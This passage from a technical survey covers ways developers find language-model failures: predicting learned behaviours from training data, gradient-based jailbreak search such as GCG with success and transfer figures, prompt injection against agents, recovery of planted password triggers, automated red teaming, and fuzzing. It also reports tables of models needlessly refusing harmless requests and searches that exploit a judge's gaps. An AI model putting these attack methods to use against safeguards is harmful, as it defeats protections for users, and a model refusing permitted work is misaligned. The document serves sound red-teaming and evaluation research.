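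Later work tries to predict such effects before training. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) used harmless-looking training data that makes a model prefer pandas. The preference rose from 13.4% to 30.0% after training, and its method had predicted 25.8%. Checks based on keywords and the text's meaning detected almost nothing.

### Predicting failures before training

Starting from a known failure limits a search to problems that somebody has already noticed. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, instead looked for everything that a set of preference pairs might teach. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features of each accepted and rejected answer, and grouped features that tended to occur together. For each group of similar training pairs, they calculated

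Δ = average difference inside the group − average difference outside it

where "difference" means how much more strongly a set of features appears in the accepted answers than in the rejected ones. A large positive Δ predicts that the model will show those features more often after training, at least on similar prompts.

Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs, with Llama-3.1-8B. Predictions for the whole dataset explained 90% of the variation in how much different features changed during training. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, partly because a single kind often made up only about 0.1% of the data. They measured the changes on prompts from Dolci, using the same features as the predictions, so accuracy on new prompts could be lower.

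The search found pairs that rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests set in a fictional world, and after training the model did comply with more harmful requests. Some pairs rewarded flattering replies to nonsensical physics theories. Others rewarded links to support services, almost all of which were invented. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the same research, also describes a group of stories in which a character's flatulence kills the fish in a pond, which few people would think to test for in advance.

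Finding the responsible data did not always lead to a repair. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, Bhalla and colleagues could restore refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of the improvement in general ability. Their most consistent method left the data in place and subtracted a score for the unwanted behaviour from the training reward. For four narrower problems, the best repair reduced the behaviour on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. Removing examples of one kind of objectionable fan fiction did not fully stop the model from learning to write it. OLMo's data from an earlier training stage contained many more such stories, which supports Rosser and Lee's suggestion that models learn some behaviours before the training stage whose data is searched.

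The training examples can also help developers find new prompts that trigger the unwanted behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues wrote prompts modelled on the groups of training examples about physics and fan fiction, and the model showed more of the behaviour on these prompts after preference training than before. A developer could also model prompts on the top-ranked matches from any of these searches, but would still need to test each one.

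## Gradient-based search for failures

A gradient-based search generates new texts, whereas most of the searches so far rank existing ones. It computes a score for how close the target model is to failing, estimates how each token affects that score, replaces a token and repeats. The developer needs no corpus or seeds, but has to express the failure as a number.

### Estimating the effect of a new token

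For jailbreaks, the number usually measures how unlikely the model is to agree to a harmful request. If x is the prompt and y is an opening sentence that agrees to the request, the loss is

L(x) = −log p(y | x)

The loss is 4.6 when the model gives y a probability of 1%, and 0.7 when the probability is 50%. A model can agree and then write something harmless, so a judge still has to check the full answer.

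With 20 tokens to choose and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 possible single replacements, too many to test at every step. GlitchMiner's gradient approximation, with the loss in place of the entropy, gives an estimate for all of them at once:

L(new) − L(old) ≈ ∇L · (e_new − e_old)

Here e_old and e_new are the input vectors of the two tokens.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes. An image search can make a pixel slightly brighter, but a text search has to swap one whole token for another, which can be a large change. Suppose that moving a token's vector a distance d in some direction changes the loss by d² − 2d. The slope at the start is −2, so the estimated change is −2d. For a token at distance 0.5, the estimate is a fall of 1 and the true fall is 0.75. For a token at distance 3, the estimate is a fall of 6, but the loss actually rises by 3, so the search would rank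 the worse token first. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the formula favours distant tokens even when they lie well off the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measured how noisy these estimates are when searching for prompts that activate chosen features of Gemma 2 2B. Among the 1,024 replacements with the best estimates, a higher rank hardly increased the chance of an improvement, though the top ranks contained more of the largest improvements. Many other good replacements had poor estimates.

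### Greedy coordinate gradient and its successors

The best-known method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It works as follows:

1. Add 20 arbitrary tokens to the end of a harmful request.
2. For each of the 20 positions, use the gradient to choose the 256 most promising replacements.
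3. Pick 512 of these 5,120 replacements at random and run the model on each to measure the exact loss.
4. Keep the one with the lowest loss and return to step 2, for 500 steps in total.

Step 3 catches many of the gradient's mistakes but requires 256,000 runs of the model. A single suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests for Vicuna-7B and 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, both models from 2023.

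*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 such methods on four newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, with the same limit on computation. GCG's average rank was about 4.5. PAL, which samples the replacements slightly differently, came first at about 3, significantly better than GCG. MAC, which also uses earlier gradients, came second at about 3.5.

AI agents can also improve these methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents mostly recombined parts of published methods and adjusted their settings. They tested the resulting methods on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens messages for harmful content. Their best method got 80% of the harmful test requests past the model, compared with 48% for the best existing method.

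The gradient may contribute little. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, and it ranked about the same as GCG. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports a similar result for prompt injection, which hides an attacker's instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. GCG succeeded about 25% of the time with the gradient and 33% with random replacements. Most of the progress therefore seems to come from measuring the loss for many replacements. A search without gradients doesn't need the model's weights, but it needs the probability of the target sentence, which a paid interface may not provide.

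### Cost per success

Ben-Tov and Sharif allowed 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per run, or about 12 minutes on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier. Processing the developer's million prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model takes as much computation as three to four such runs. Each run produces one suffix, which may work on many requests.

Hofer and colleagues report longer runs. Against an agent based on Qwen3-4B, GCG took about 1.5 hours per run on an H200 chip and succeeded 23% of the time, or 6.5 hours per success. Injections written by GPT-5 took 0.6 hours per run and succeeded 45% of the time, or 1.3 hours per success, plus the price of using GPT-5.

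Success also depends heavily on the task. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), GCG had no success against Qwen3-4B on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

### Transfer to other models

A developer without access to the target model's weights can optimise a prompt on an open model and try it on the target. In 2023, Zou and colleagues tried a few suffixes optimised on open models. For 86.6% of harmful requests, at least one suffix worked on GPT-3.5, compared with 46.9% on GPT-4 and only 2.1% on Claude 2. They suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

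Transfer to newer closed models is much weaker. Hofer and colleagues took injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B at least once and tried them on other models. The table shows how often the injections succeeded.

| Model | Optimised for one task | Optimised for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
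| GPT-5 | under 2% | under 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Even light fine-tuning can break a suffix. *Snare* (2026) found that transfer fell sharply between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. A suffix that stops working after an update is therefore only weak evidence that the developer has fixed the underlying fault.

### Exciting neurons linked to failure

GCG's loss depends only on the model's output. A search can instead optimize for an internal state associated with failure, which makes it more like a similarity search.

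Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, did this for small image classifiers. They borrowed an idea from software debugging, where a line of code is suspicious if failed tests run it more often than passed ones. One of their scores for a neuron is

suspicion = F / (F + P)

where F is the share of failed tests in which the neuron is active and P is the share of passed tests in which it is active. A neuron that is active in 75% of failures and 10% of passes scores 0.75/0.85, or 0.88.

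They then took images that the network had classified correctly and changed the pixels slightly to increase the activations of the most suspicious neurons. On one network that classifies handwritten digits, targeting ten suspicious neurons reduced accuracy on these images to between 20% and 23%, depending on the score used, compared with 75% for ten random neurons. On a network that classifies small photographs, two of the three scores worked far better than random choice, but the third did worse. Altering each digit image took about a second, and each photograph about 24 seconds.

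Like a similarity search, DeepFault uses known failures to determine which internal signals to look for. But it creates inputs with those signals instead of finding existing ones, and its small pixel changes have no direct equivalent in text.

### Optimising text or retrieving it

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, adapted GCG to find readable prompts that strongly activate a chosen neuron. Their method maximises

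f(t) − λH(t)

where f(t) is the neuron's activation on prompt t, and H(t) is the average of −log p over the prompt's tokens, which is high when a language model finds the text surprising. A larger λ gives more natural text but usually a weaker activation. The best value varies between neurons, so the method tries eight at once.

One neuron in Pythia-12B, an older open model, responded to phrases that introduce an example. The search found that the neuron also responded to the misspelling "exmaple", and that it responded more strongly to odd combinations of "for example" and "i.e." than to ordinary text. Thompson and colleagues thought some of these prompts would be almost impossible to find in the training data. A nearest-neighbour search of that data would therefore miss them.

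Thompson and colleagues compared optimisation with retrieval from existing text. They chose random directions in the model's activations and looked for prompts that matched each one, both by optimisation and by scanning 100 million tokens of training text. Optimisation found closer matches when any text was allowed, but the scan did slightly better when they kept only prompts about as predictable as ordinary text. Scanning also takes less time per direction when the developer has many directions, because one scan can serve thousands of them, while each optimisation took about 200 seconds.

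Later versions of the method did better. In the *ContextBench* tests (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), these versions activated about 95% of features more strongly than the best examples from training text did, though the limit on unnatural prompts was looser.

A strong activation is not necessarily a failure, so Graham and colleagues also tested models with planted faults. One model gave wrong answers to science questions whenever a password appeared in the prompt. Optimising for wrong answers recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts, and never recovered a password of two or three tokens. The search improves one token at a time, and part of a password has no effect.

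Another model gave wrong answers when a system log contained signs that somebody was auditing the model. As before, searching for the behaviour failed to recover the trigger. The researchers then trained a probe on examples of the trigger and optimised prompts towards the probe's direction. The resulting prompts caused wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. This is good evidence that known triggers can guide a search to new ones, although the known and new triggers all belonged to one planted family.

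The advantage was much smaller for jailbreaks. Ben-Tov and Sharif added a loss term that steered activations along the direction associated with refusal, and the resulting suffixes worked only slightly better on new requests.

### Whether users would meet these failures

GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish that no ordinary user would type. *SECA* (2025) argues that such prompts reveal little about hallucinations in realistic use, and searches for rewordings that keep a question's meaning. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adapts GCG by having another language model propose words that fit the context and using the gradient only to rank them.

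A penalty on surprising text doesn't guarantee a sensible prompt. In one of Graham and colleagues' tasks, the method had to edit a story so that "rash" became a more likely description of a healthcare plan. It added a nonsensical sentence about shingles and fever, which made the word likely in its medical sense.

None of these studies measured how often people send prompts like the optimised ones, so there is little evidence that optimised inputs expose failures that ordinary users would meet. Optimised inputs are more relevant to attackers, who can send any text. The developer could use a readable optimised prompt as a seed, search the log for similar prompts and test whether those fail too.

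### Many suffixes, one weakness

Repeated runs can keep finding the same weakness. *AnchorRep* (2026) took 15 suffixes, each optimised for one harmful request, and tested them on other requests. The suffixes from the least successful optimisations transferred best, working on 71.3% of the other requests. The best single suffix, optimised for a request about hacking databases, worked on 93.1%. Counting each suffix as a separate failure family would greatly overstate the number of families.

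In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests.

They also tested whether a suffix was more likely to work on requests similar to the one it was optimised for. This is one of the few direct comparisons between the target model's own activations and an external embedding. On Qwen2.5-3B, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the odds of success by 92% when similarity was measured with the model's activations, and by 25% when it was measured with the external embedding. The activations were the better predictor on all four models, but similarity never explained more than 4.8% of the variation in success. How far a suffix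 moved the activations away from the refusal direction predicted success better than similarity did.

### Starting from retrieved prompts

The developer could combine the two kinds of search. A similarity search would first retrieve prompts close to the seeds. The developer would test them and choose those that came closest to failing, as measured by the loss. A gradient-based search would then edit these prompts, with a penalty for unnatural text, and a judge would check the results before they became new seeds.

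Starting a gradient-based search from retrieved prompts could help because these searches often get stuck, and the starting text affects where. Cardoso and colleagues found that starting from text written by a model beat starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Retrieved prompts would be readable and perhaps already close to a failure, and editing them could reach inputs outside the corpus. At 12 minutes per run, refining 20 prompts would take about four hours on one H100, and refining a thousand would take more than eight days.

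GlitchMiner combines neighbours with gradients for single tokens, but the full procedure appears to be untested on whole prompts. In the closest test, Ben-Tov and Sharif started a search on Gemma-3-12B from a handwritten jailbreak instead of arbitrary tokens. The median success of the resulting suffixes on 100 other requests more than doubled, though results varied more between runs. They chose the starting text by hand, so it is unclear whether retrieved neighbours would work as well.

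The developer would also have to test each starting prompt unedited. Ben-Tov and Sharif had the most success with a longer handwritten template, but most of that success came from the template rather than the optimisation.

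## Prompts written by language models

A developer can have a language model write any number of prompts, rather than write a template by hand as Ben-Tov and Sharif did. Researchers call this automated red teaming. A writer model produces prompts, the target model answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The highest-scoring prompts then guide what the writer produces next. The developer can start from the five known failures or just a description of the failure, and doesn't need a log to search or the target model's weights.

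### Why trained writers repeat themselves

Perez, Huang and colleagues tested an early version of this loop in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They had a model write half a million questions for a chatbot without showing it any examples, and the chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%. They then tried several ways of using these results to write better questions. Including earlier questions as examples in the model's prompt raised the failure rate and kept the questions about as varied. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring questions more likely, raised the rate to over 40%, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible".

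Reward alone gives the writer no reason to vary its prompts. If one kind of prompt succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, the highest average score comes from writing only the first kind. Researchers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original writer. With this penalty, the ideal writer produces prompt x with probability

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) e^(r(x)/β)

where p₀(x) is the original probability, r(x) is the average score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the two kinds were equally common at first. With β = 0.1, the first kind becomes 2.7 times as common as the second. With β = 0.01, it becomes about 22,000 times as common, so the second kind practically disappears. Li, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, dealt with this by adding a training objective for finding diverse strategies.

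The opposite problem is having no reward to learn from. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the target model refuses every request, all the prompts score zero and the writer can't tell which came closest. In 2025, Chowdhury, Schwettmann and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, proposed a solution called the propensity bound. They sampled answers from a modified model that fails more readily, then adjusted the score for how likely the original model was to give the same answers. Suppose half of the modified model's answers are failures, and the original model is a thousandth as likely to write each of them. These failures then make up 0.05% of the original model's answers, so ordinary testing would find only about one in every 2,000 answers.

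3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page profiling the lab, reports that writers trained this way found previously unknown failures in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Some of these models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-looking prompts. In tests by Burzyński and colleagues on newer models, the propensity bound worked well for a writer trained on eight behaviours together, but mostly failed for one trained on a single behaviour.

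### How SURF works

SURF, a tool from Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, searches without training the writer. It describes prompts by attributes, which are short statements such as "The query is in Russian". A language model produced the list of attributes by describing the prompts in Tülu 3's training data. The developer supplies a rule, for example that the assistant should not contradict a user who is right, and the search runs as follows:

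1. Pick up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits them all. Repeat until there are 360 prompts.
2. Run the target model on each prompt and have a judge score the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it breaks the rule. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
3. Add the results to those from earlier rounds and keep only the highest-scoring ones.
4. Weight each attribute by the total score of the saved prompts that have it.
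5. Write 360 new prompts, picking attributes in proportion to their weights, and return to step 2.

If saved prompt j has score sⱼ and attributes Aⱼ, the weight of attribute a is

w(a) = Σ sⱼ · 1[a ∈ Aⱼ]

where the last term is 1 if the prompt has the attribute and 0 otherwise. Suppose the search has saved three prompts:

- a formally worded yes-or-no question, with a score of 90
- a formally worded question about history, with a score of 80
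- a yes-or-no question about cooking, with a score of 70

Formal wording then has a weight of 170, the yes-or-no format 160, history 80 and cooking 70. The next round picks formal wording 35% of the time and cooking 15% of the time.

A search usually levels off after 5 to 15 rounds. An attribute that appears in none of the saved prompts has a weight of zero, so the search cannot pick it again. Murray and colleagues therefore run about 15 searches in parallel, which settle on different kinds of prompts.

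Like SEA, SURF searches near known failures, but it measures nearness by shared attributes instead of vector distance. A developer can therefore read what a new prompt has in common with an old failure. But like an external embedding, the attributes describe only the text, not how the target model processes it. The formula also ignores prompts that passed, so if formal wording causes the failures, a history topic that appears alongside it still gains weight, and only later rounds can separate the two.

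### What SURF found

Murray and colleagues looked for behaviour that is normal in one setting but wrong in another, such as writing code that nobody asked for. For each search, the table shows the percentage of the 75 final prompts that broke the rule.

| Model | Unneeded code | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | Contradicting a correct user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
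| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 39 | 9 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 91 | 39 | 100 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 63 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 13 |
| Tülu 3 | 47 | 100 | 85 | 97 |

These percentages cover only the search's best finds, so they aren't failure rates in ordinary use. SURF filled its whole list with needless refusals for Sonnet 4.5 (100%) but found almost none for Opus 4.5 (1%), where other searches might find more. The table has no figures for prompts written at random, so it can't be used to calculate lift.

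Most of the triggers belong to a wider group of prompts that cause the same failure, so the failures do not usually depend on the exact wording. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version. Failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered them only slightly.

A small change in wording can still turn a failing prompt in such a group into one that passes. Claude Haiku 4.5 often rejected correct sums, in one case saying that 5+8=13 was incorrect and the correct answer was 5+8=13. It answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never to "Can 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". These prompts would be very close together in most external embeddings, so a search ranked by similarity would test several versions that pass along with those that fail.

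Murray and colleagues ran these tests without a system prompt, the instructions that a company adds before a user's message. When they added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce. Developers should therefore test with the system prompt they plan to deploy.

### Tracing the failures with TURF

Murray and colleagues also built TURF, which searches the training data for the cause of a failure. A language model first writes ten attributes for every training prompt and ten for every answer. An external encoder turns these attributes into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups.

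One judge describes a failing answer without seeing the rule it broke, so the judge can't simply write that the answer broke the rule. A second judge, which sees the rule, picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data and counts how often each group of prompt attributes occurs alongside them. The failing prompt's attribute with the highest count is the suspected cause.

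SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unwanted code when a prompt used formal language. TURF connected this to coding data full of elaborate vocabulary, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. A raw count can mislead, though, because an attribute that is common throughout the data will score highly for almost any failure. Dividing the count by the attribute's overall frequency would correct for this, just as lift corrects precision.

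Murray and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 to test one possible reason it rejected true claims, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 of its roughly 940,000 training examples correctly rejected questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Removing these examples made the model reject fewer true claims, and so did adding examples that accepted true claims. Every version still rejected over 90% of the false claims.

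When designing TURF, Murray and colleagues found that embedding short descriptions of single attributes worked much better than embedding whole prompts, whose vectors mixed up topic and writing style. A developer restricted to an external encoder could likewise embed descriptions of the seeds and the logged prompts, though having a model describe a million prompts would take far more computing than embedding them directly.

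### Categories of ordinary queries

A failure matters more if many users are likely to trigger it. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of queries instead of single prompts. One of their examples is "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." If one in 10,000 queries falls in a category and 20% of the answers to those queries break a rule, a million queries will produce about 20 failures, even if no two users write the same thing.

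Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million public queries, about 85% of them from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had a language model list the attributes of each. They used this data to train one model that generates categories and another that writes queries within a given category. A third model scores how badly each answer breaks a principle such as "The assistant should not be sexist". A category's score is the average over 16 queries.

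Rahn and colleagues developed two search algorithms. One of them, category-level reinforcement learning, trains the category generator to produce high-scoring categories. It leaves the query writer unchanged, so the queries stay natural and varied even as the categories become more extreme. Rewarding the generator for the single worst answer in a category led to higher average scores than rewarding it for the average.

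Query-category iteration involves no further training. It keeps the five highest-scoring queries found so far and has a language model describe what they share in five attributes. The method then generates 240 new queries. Forty use one of the five attributes, forty use two, and so on up to all five, and the last forty come from random categories. If the failures continue when an attribute is missing, that attribute probably didn't cause them. The random queries give the search a way to discover something new, which SURF lacks after its first round.

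Rahn and colleagues tested 12 principles and found surprising failures across seven models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1-Mini. They compared both algorithms with random sampling on four of these models, using all 12 principles only for Llama-3.1-8B. Each search could send the target model up to 102,400 queries. Both algorithms beat random sampling in every comparison. The table shows the score of the best category each method found for GPT-4.1-Mini.

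| Type of violation | Random sampling | Category-level reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Abuse | −1.06 | 7.75 | 3.26 |
| Illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

The scores come from a model trained to predict which of two answers is worse. They are not failure rates and are comparable only within a row. If two scores differ by d, the higher-scoring answer is worse with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), so the gap of about 4 for illegal activity corresponds to a probability of 98%. Reinforcement learning usually ended with the higher score, but query-category iteration improved faster and would suit a developer who can make fewer queries.

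Both algorithms often found queries that looked like deliberate attempts to provoke the model, so Rahn and colleagues added a filter that gives the lowest possible score to queries that openly ask for bad behaviour. With the filter, they found that Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested felonies, such as staging insurance claims, when asked for a short list of business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal. Llama-3.1-8B often predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a timeline of the distant future. Rahn and colleagues suspect that such combinations of language, format and topic trigger accidental patterns in the training data, like those that Murray and colleagues traced.

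### Broad and local search in ProbeLLM

*ProbeLLM* looks for wrong answers to questions that have a verifiable answer. Starting from existing test questions, it uses a language model to write new ones and switches between a broad and a local search. The broad search groups the questions asked so far using an external embedding, shows the writer model one question from each group and asks for a question on a different topic. The local search changes details of an earlier question, such as a name. The writer model can run code or search the web to check the correct answer.

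To decide which earlier question to build on, ProbeLLM gives each candidate v a score:

score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v))

Here N(v) is the number of new questions that came from v, E(v) is how many of them the target model got wrong, and N(u) is the same count as N(v) but for u, the question that v came from. The second term favours questions that the search has rarely built on. Suppose β is 0.2 and N(u) is 22. A question that led to 12 errors in 20 tries scores 0.68, and one that led to one error in two tries scores 0.75. The search chooses the second, although its error rate is lower, because two tries give little evidence of how often it leads to errors.

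On questions based on MMLU, a general knowledge test, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 36% wrong and the older Llama-3.1-8B got 86% wrong. Two earlier automated methods, AutoDetect and PAIR, produced error rates of 67% and 46% on Llama when the same language model wrote the questions.

ProbeLLM then groups the errors into failure families. It embeds each question together with a description of what went wrong, so that the groups depend on the mistake as well as the topic. To describe a group, a language model compares typical errors with borderline ones and their nearest correctly answered questions, which serve the same purpose as matched non-failures in a similarity search. For DeepSeek-V3.2, this produced 10 groups, while the errors on existing tests produced 4. When the researchers pooled equal numbers of errors from both sources, few groups contained errors from both. This suggests that the writer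 found new kinds of failure, but the separation may partly reflect the writer's style, since Fomin found that external embeddings tend to group texts by source.

### Writing variants to train defences

A developer who has only a few known failures may also need more examples of them to repair the model. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) used a language model to write variants of a few observed jailbreaks, then used the variants to train defences. Close copies are useful for this purpose because a defence trained on five jailbreaks might learn only their exact wording, while hundreds of variants can help it recognise the technique. But the variants will help against a new technique only if it has something in common with the old ones, and the results of Kirch and colleagues suggest that it often does not.

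*ProbeLLM* reports that training two models on the errors it had found improved their results on difficult questions without lowering their scores on general tests. The gains grew until the training set reached about 150 to 200 examples, then shrank slightly, perhaps because the extra examples repeated the same narrow mistakes.

### What the tests cost

A writer-based search usually needs many more tests than a similarity search. For one rule and one target model, SURF with 15 parallel runs writes 5,400 prompts a round, or 27,000 to 81,000 over 5 to 15 rounds. Each prompt requires an answer and a judgement. Judging 81,000 answers would cost about $54 at the price per answer Goodfire paid for GPT-5-mini, but Murray and colleagues used a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, as their judge.

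*ProbeLLM* costs up to $0.10 per question, mostly because the writer uses tools and the judge checks every answer. At an error rate of 36%, that comes to at most $0.28 per wrong answer. SEA cost $0.006 per wrong answer, though it tested different models and could take its answers directly from Wikipedia.

If a log already contains enough triggers, searching it therefore probably takes fewer resources than having a language model write new prompts. None of these studies compared a prompt-writing model with a similarity search on the same target model with the same number of tests. The closest comparison, between SEA and Automated Capability Discovery, counted different things for the two methods.

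### How realistic the prompts are

Prompts from a language model are usually readable, unlike most of GCG's suffixes, but users may never send them. Even a query writer trained on real chats, like the one Rahn and colleagues used, can be given a combination of five attributes that almost never occurs. The developer can check for this by searching the log for queries that fit the category and testing the target model on them.

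Real traffic can also directly improve the model that writes the prompts. *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) describes how Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in a mental health crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic looked for patterns in their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised summaries, so they did not have to share the chats themselves. Transluce used the summaries to make the simulated users more lifelike.

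### Failures the writer would not think of

A language model that writes prompts tends to produce what its training and instructions suggest. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) tested this by asking the model to take on different roles. Both expert and ordinary-user roles made the prompts more varied than the original method did. When the model played red-teaming experts, 16% of the attacks succeeded, about 45% more than with the original method. When it played ordinary users, attacks succeeded less often than with the original method. In the original method, the most common words in successful prompts came mainly from one style of attack, historical scenarios.

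Attributes reduce this dependence because the search picks the combinations, and some would never occur to a person or a model. But SURF can only combine attributes on its list. If a failure depends on something the describing model overlooked, such as an unusual space between two words, no weighting of the attributes can steer the search toward it. The writer may also refuse to help. Burzyński and colleagues found that some writers still refused to write red-teaming prompts after training.

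Perez and colleagues concluded that prompts written by people and prompts written by a language model elicit different failures. They compared their model's questions with a collection that people had written to provoke chatbots. Of the human questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those the model wrote without further training and at most 19% after reinforcement learning.

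### Searching for the judge's mistakes

Any search guided by a judge's scores can end up finding inputs that the judge wrongly marks as failures. A random sample contains these false alarms only at their usual rate, but a language model writing prompts will produce more like any false alarm that receives a high score. A more effective search does this faster. The problem is worst for rare failures, because a mistake by the judge may be much easier to trigger than a real failure.

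While building a public catalogue of strange behaviour in six open models, researchers at Transluce found that automated searches often exploited gaps in the judge's instructions (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026, *WeirdChat*). An early version of the self-harm judge, for example, counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. For each behaviour, a person reviewed the search results and labelled the real failures. A language model then revised the judge's instructions, and the researchers repeated the process until the judge consistently agreed with the person.

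Checking the judge on the answers that the search returns is more informative than checking it on a random sample, because a judge might be wrong on only 1% of random answers but on most of those the search returns. The developer should also use a different judge for the final count, so that the search cannot have adapted to it, and preferably have a person check some of its decisions.

### What a writer can reach

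The catalogue contains over 1,300 patterns of behaviour and 175,000 transcripts. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of answers to a prompt and others in nearly all. In one transcript, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when a user asked in English about sacrificing one passenger to save a lifeboat. Chowdhury and colleagues do not know why. A developer's log might contain a similar prompt, but a search would be unlikely to rank it highly unless the developer already had a similar failure to use as a seed.

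A language model can also write prompts that no log contains. Choosing five attributes from a list of just 1,000 gives about 8 × 10¹² possible sets, or eight million for every prompt in the developer's log. New prompts matter most before release, when the developer has no traffic from the new model, and for new products that people will use differently from old ones. However, the share of failures that this method finds (its recall) is unknown. If 15 runs of SURF find nothing, the new model may still have failures that a different writer model, set of attributes or judge would find.

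## Fuzzing and activation coverage

Fuzzing tests software by running it on many altered inputs and seeing which ones make it fail. Many fuzzers also track what the program does with each input. If an input makes the program do something new, the fuzzer keeps that input and alters it further, even if the program didn't fail. A single random change rarely exposes a fault, but a series of changes that each produce new behaviour may.

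In fuzzing, an input often counts as doing something new if it runs a part of the code that no earlier input has run. Code coverage is the share of the code that the inputs have run so far. This measure is nearly useless for neural networks because a network multiplies every input by the same matrices, so harmful and harmless answers come from the same lines of code. Testers therefore look at the network's activations instead.

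### Counting active neurons

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage. A neuron here is a single entry in the activations, and it counts as covered if at least one test input raises it above a threshold t:

coverage = covered neurons / all neurons

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network with six neurons, where coverage is 67% at t = 0 and 17% at t = 0.75. Coverage also can no longer guide a search once it is close to 100%, and a few inputs may be enough to reach that level. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) cites an earlier finding that 25 random images activated nearly all the neurons in a network that classifies handwritten digits.

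### How TensorFuzz decides what is new

Odena and Goodfellow replaced the count of neurons with a nearest-neighbour search. Their tool, TensorFuzz, works as follows:

1. Start with a collection of valid inputs, which need not be failures.
2. Pick an input from the collection, favouring recent additions.
3. Change it at random. For an image, add noise. For a text, delete, insert or replace one character.
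4. Run the network and record its activations, often only those from the last layer or the one before it.
5. If the network breaks the tester's rule, save the input as a failure.
6. Find the closest activation vector on record. If it is more than a distance L away, add the new input to the collection. Return to step 2.

The distance L matters because almost every input produces slightly different activations. If any difference counted as new, TensorFuzz would keep nearly everything.

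A similarity search uses the same kind of lookup for the opposite purpose, to find inputs whose activations are close to those of a known failure. Suppose activations have two entries, and the developer has tested one prompt with activations (6, 8), which failed, and one with activations (0, 0), which passed. The table shows what each method would do with four new prompts if L is 4 and both methods use straight-line distance.

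| Prompt | Activations | Distance to the failure | Distance to the nearest tested prompt | Place in a similarity search | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 7) | 1 | 1 | 1st | Discards |
| B | (3, 4) | 5 | 5 | 2nd | Keeps |
| C | (12, 0) | 10 | 10 | 4th | Keeps |
| D | (0, 1) | 9.2 | 1 | 3rd | Discards |

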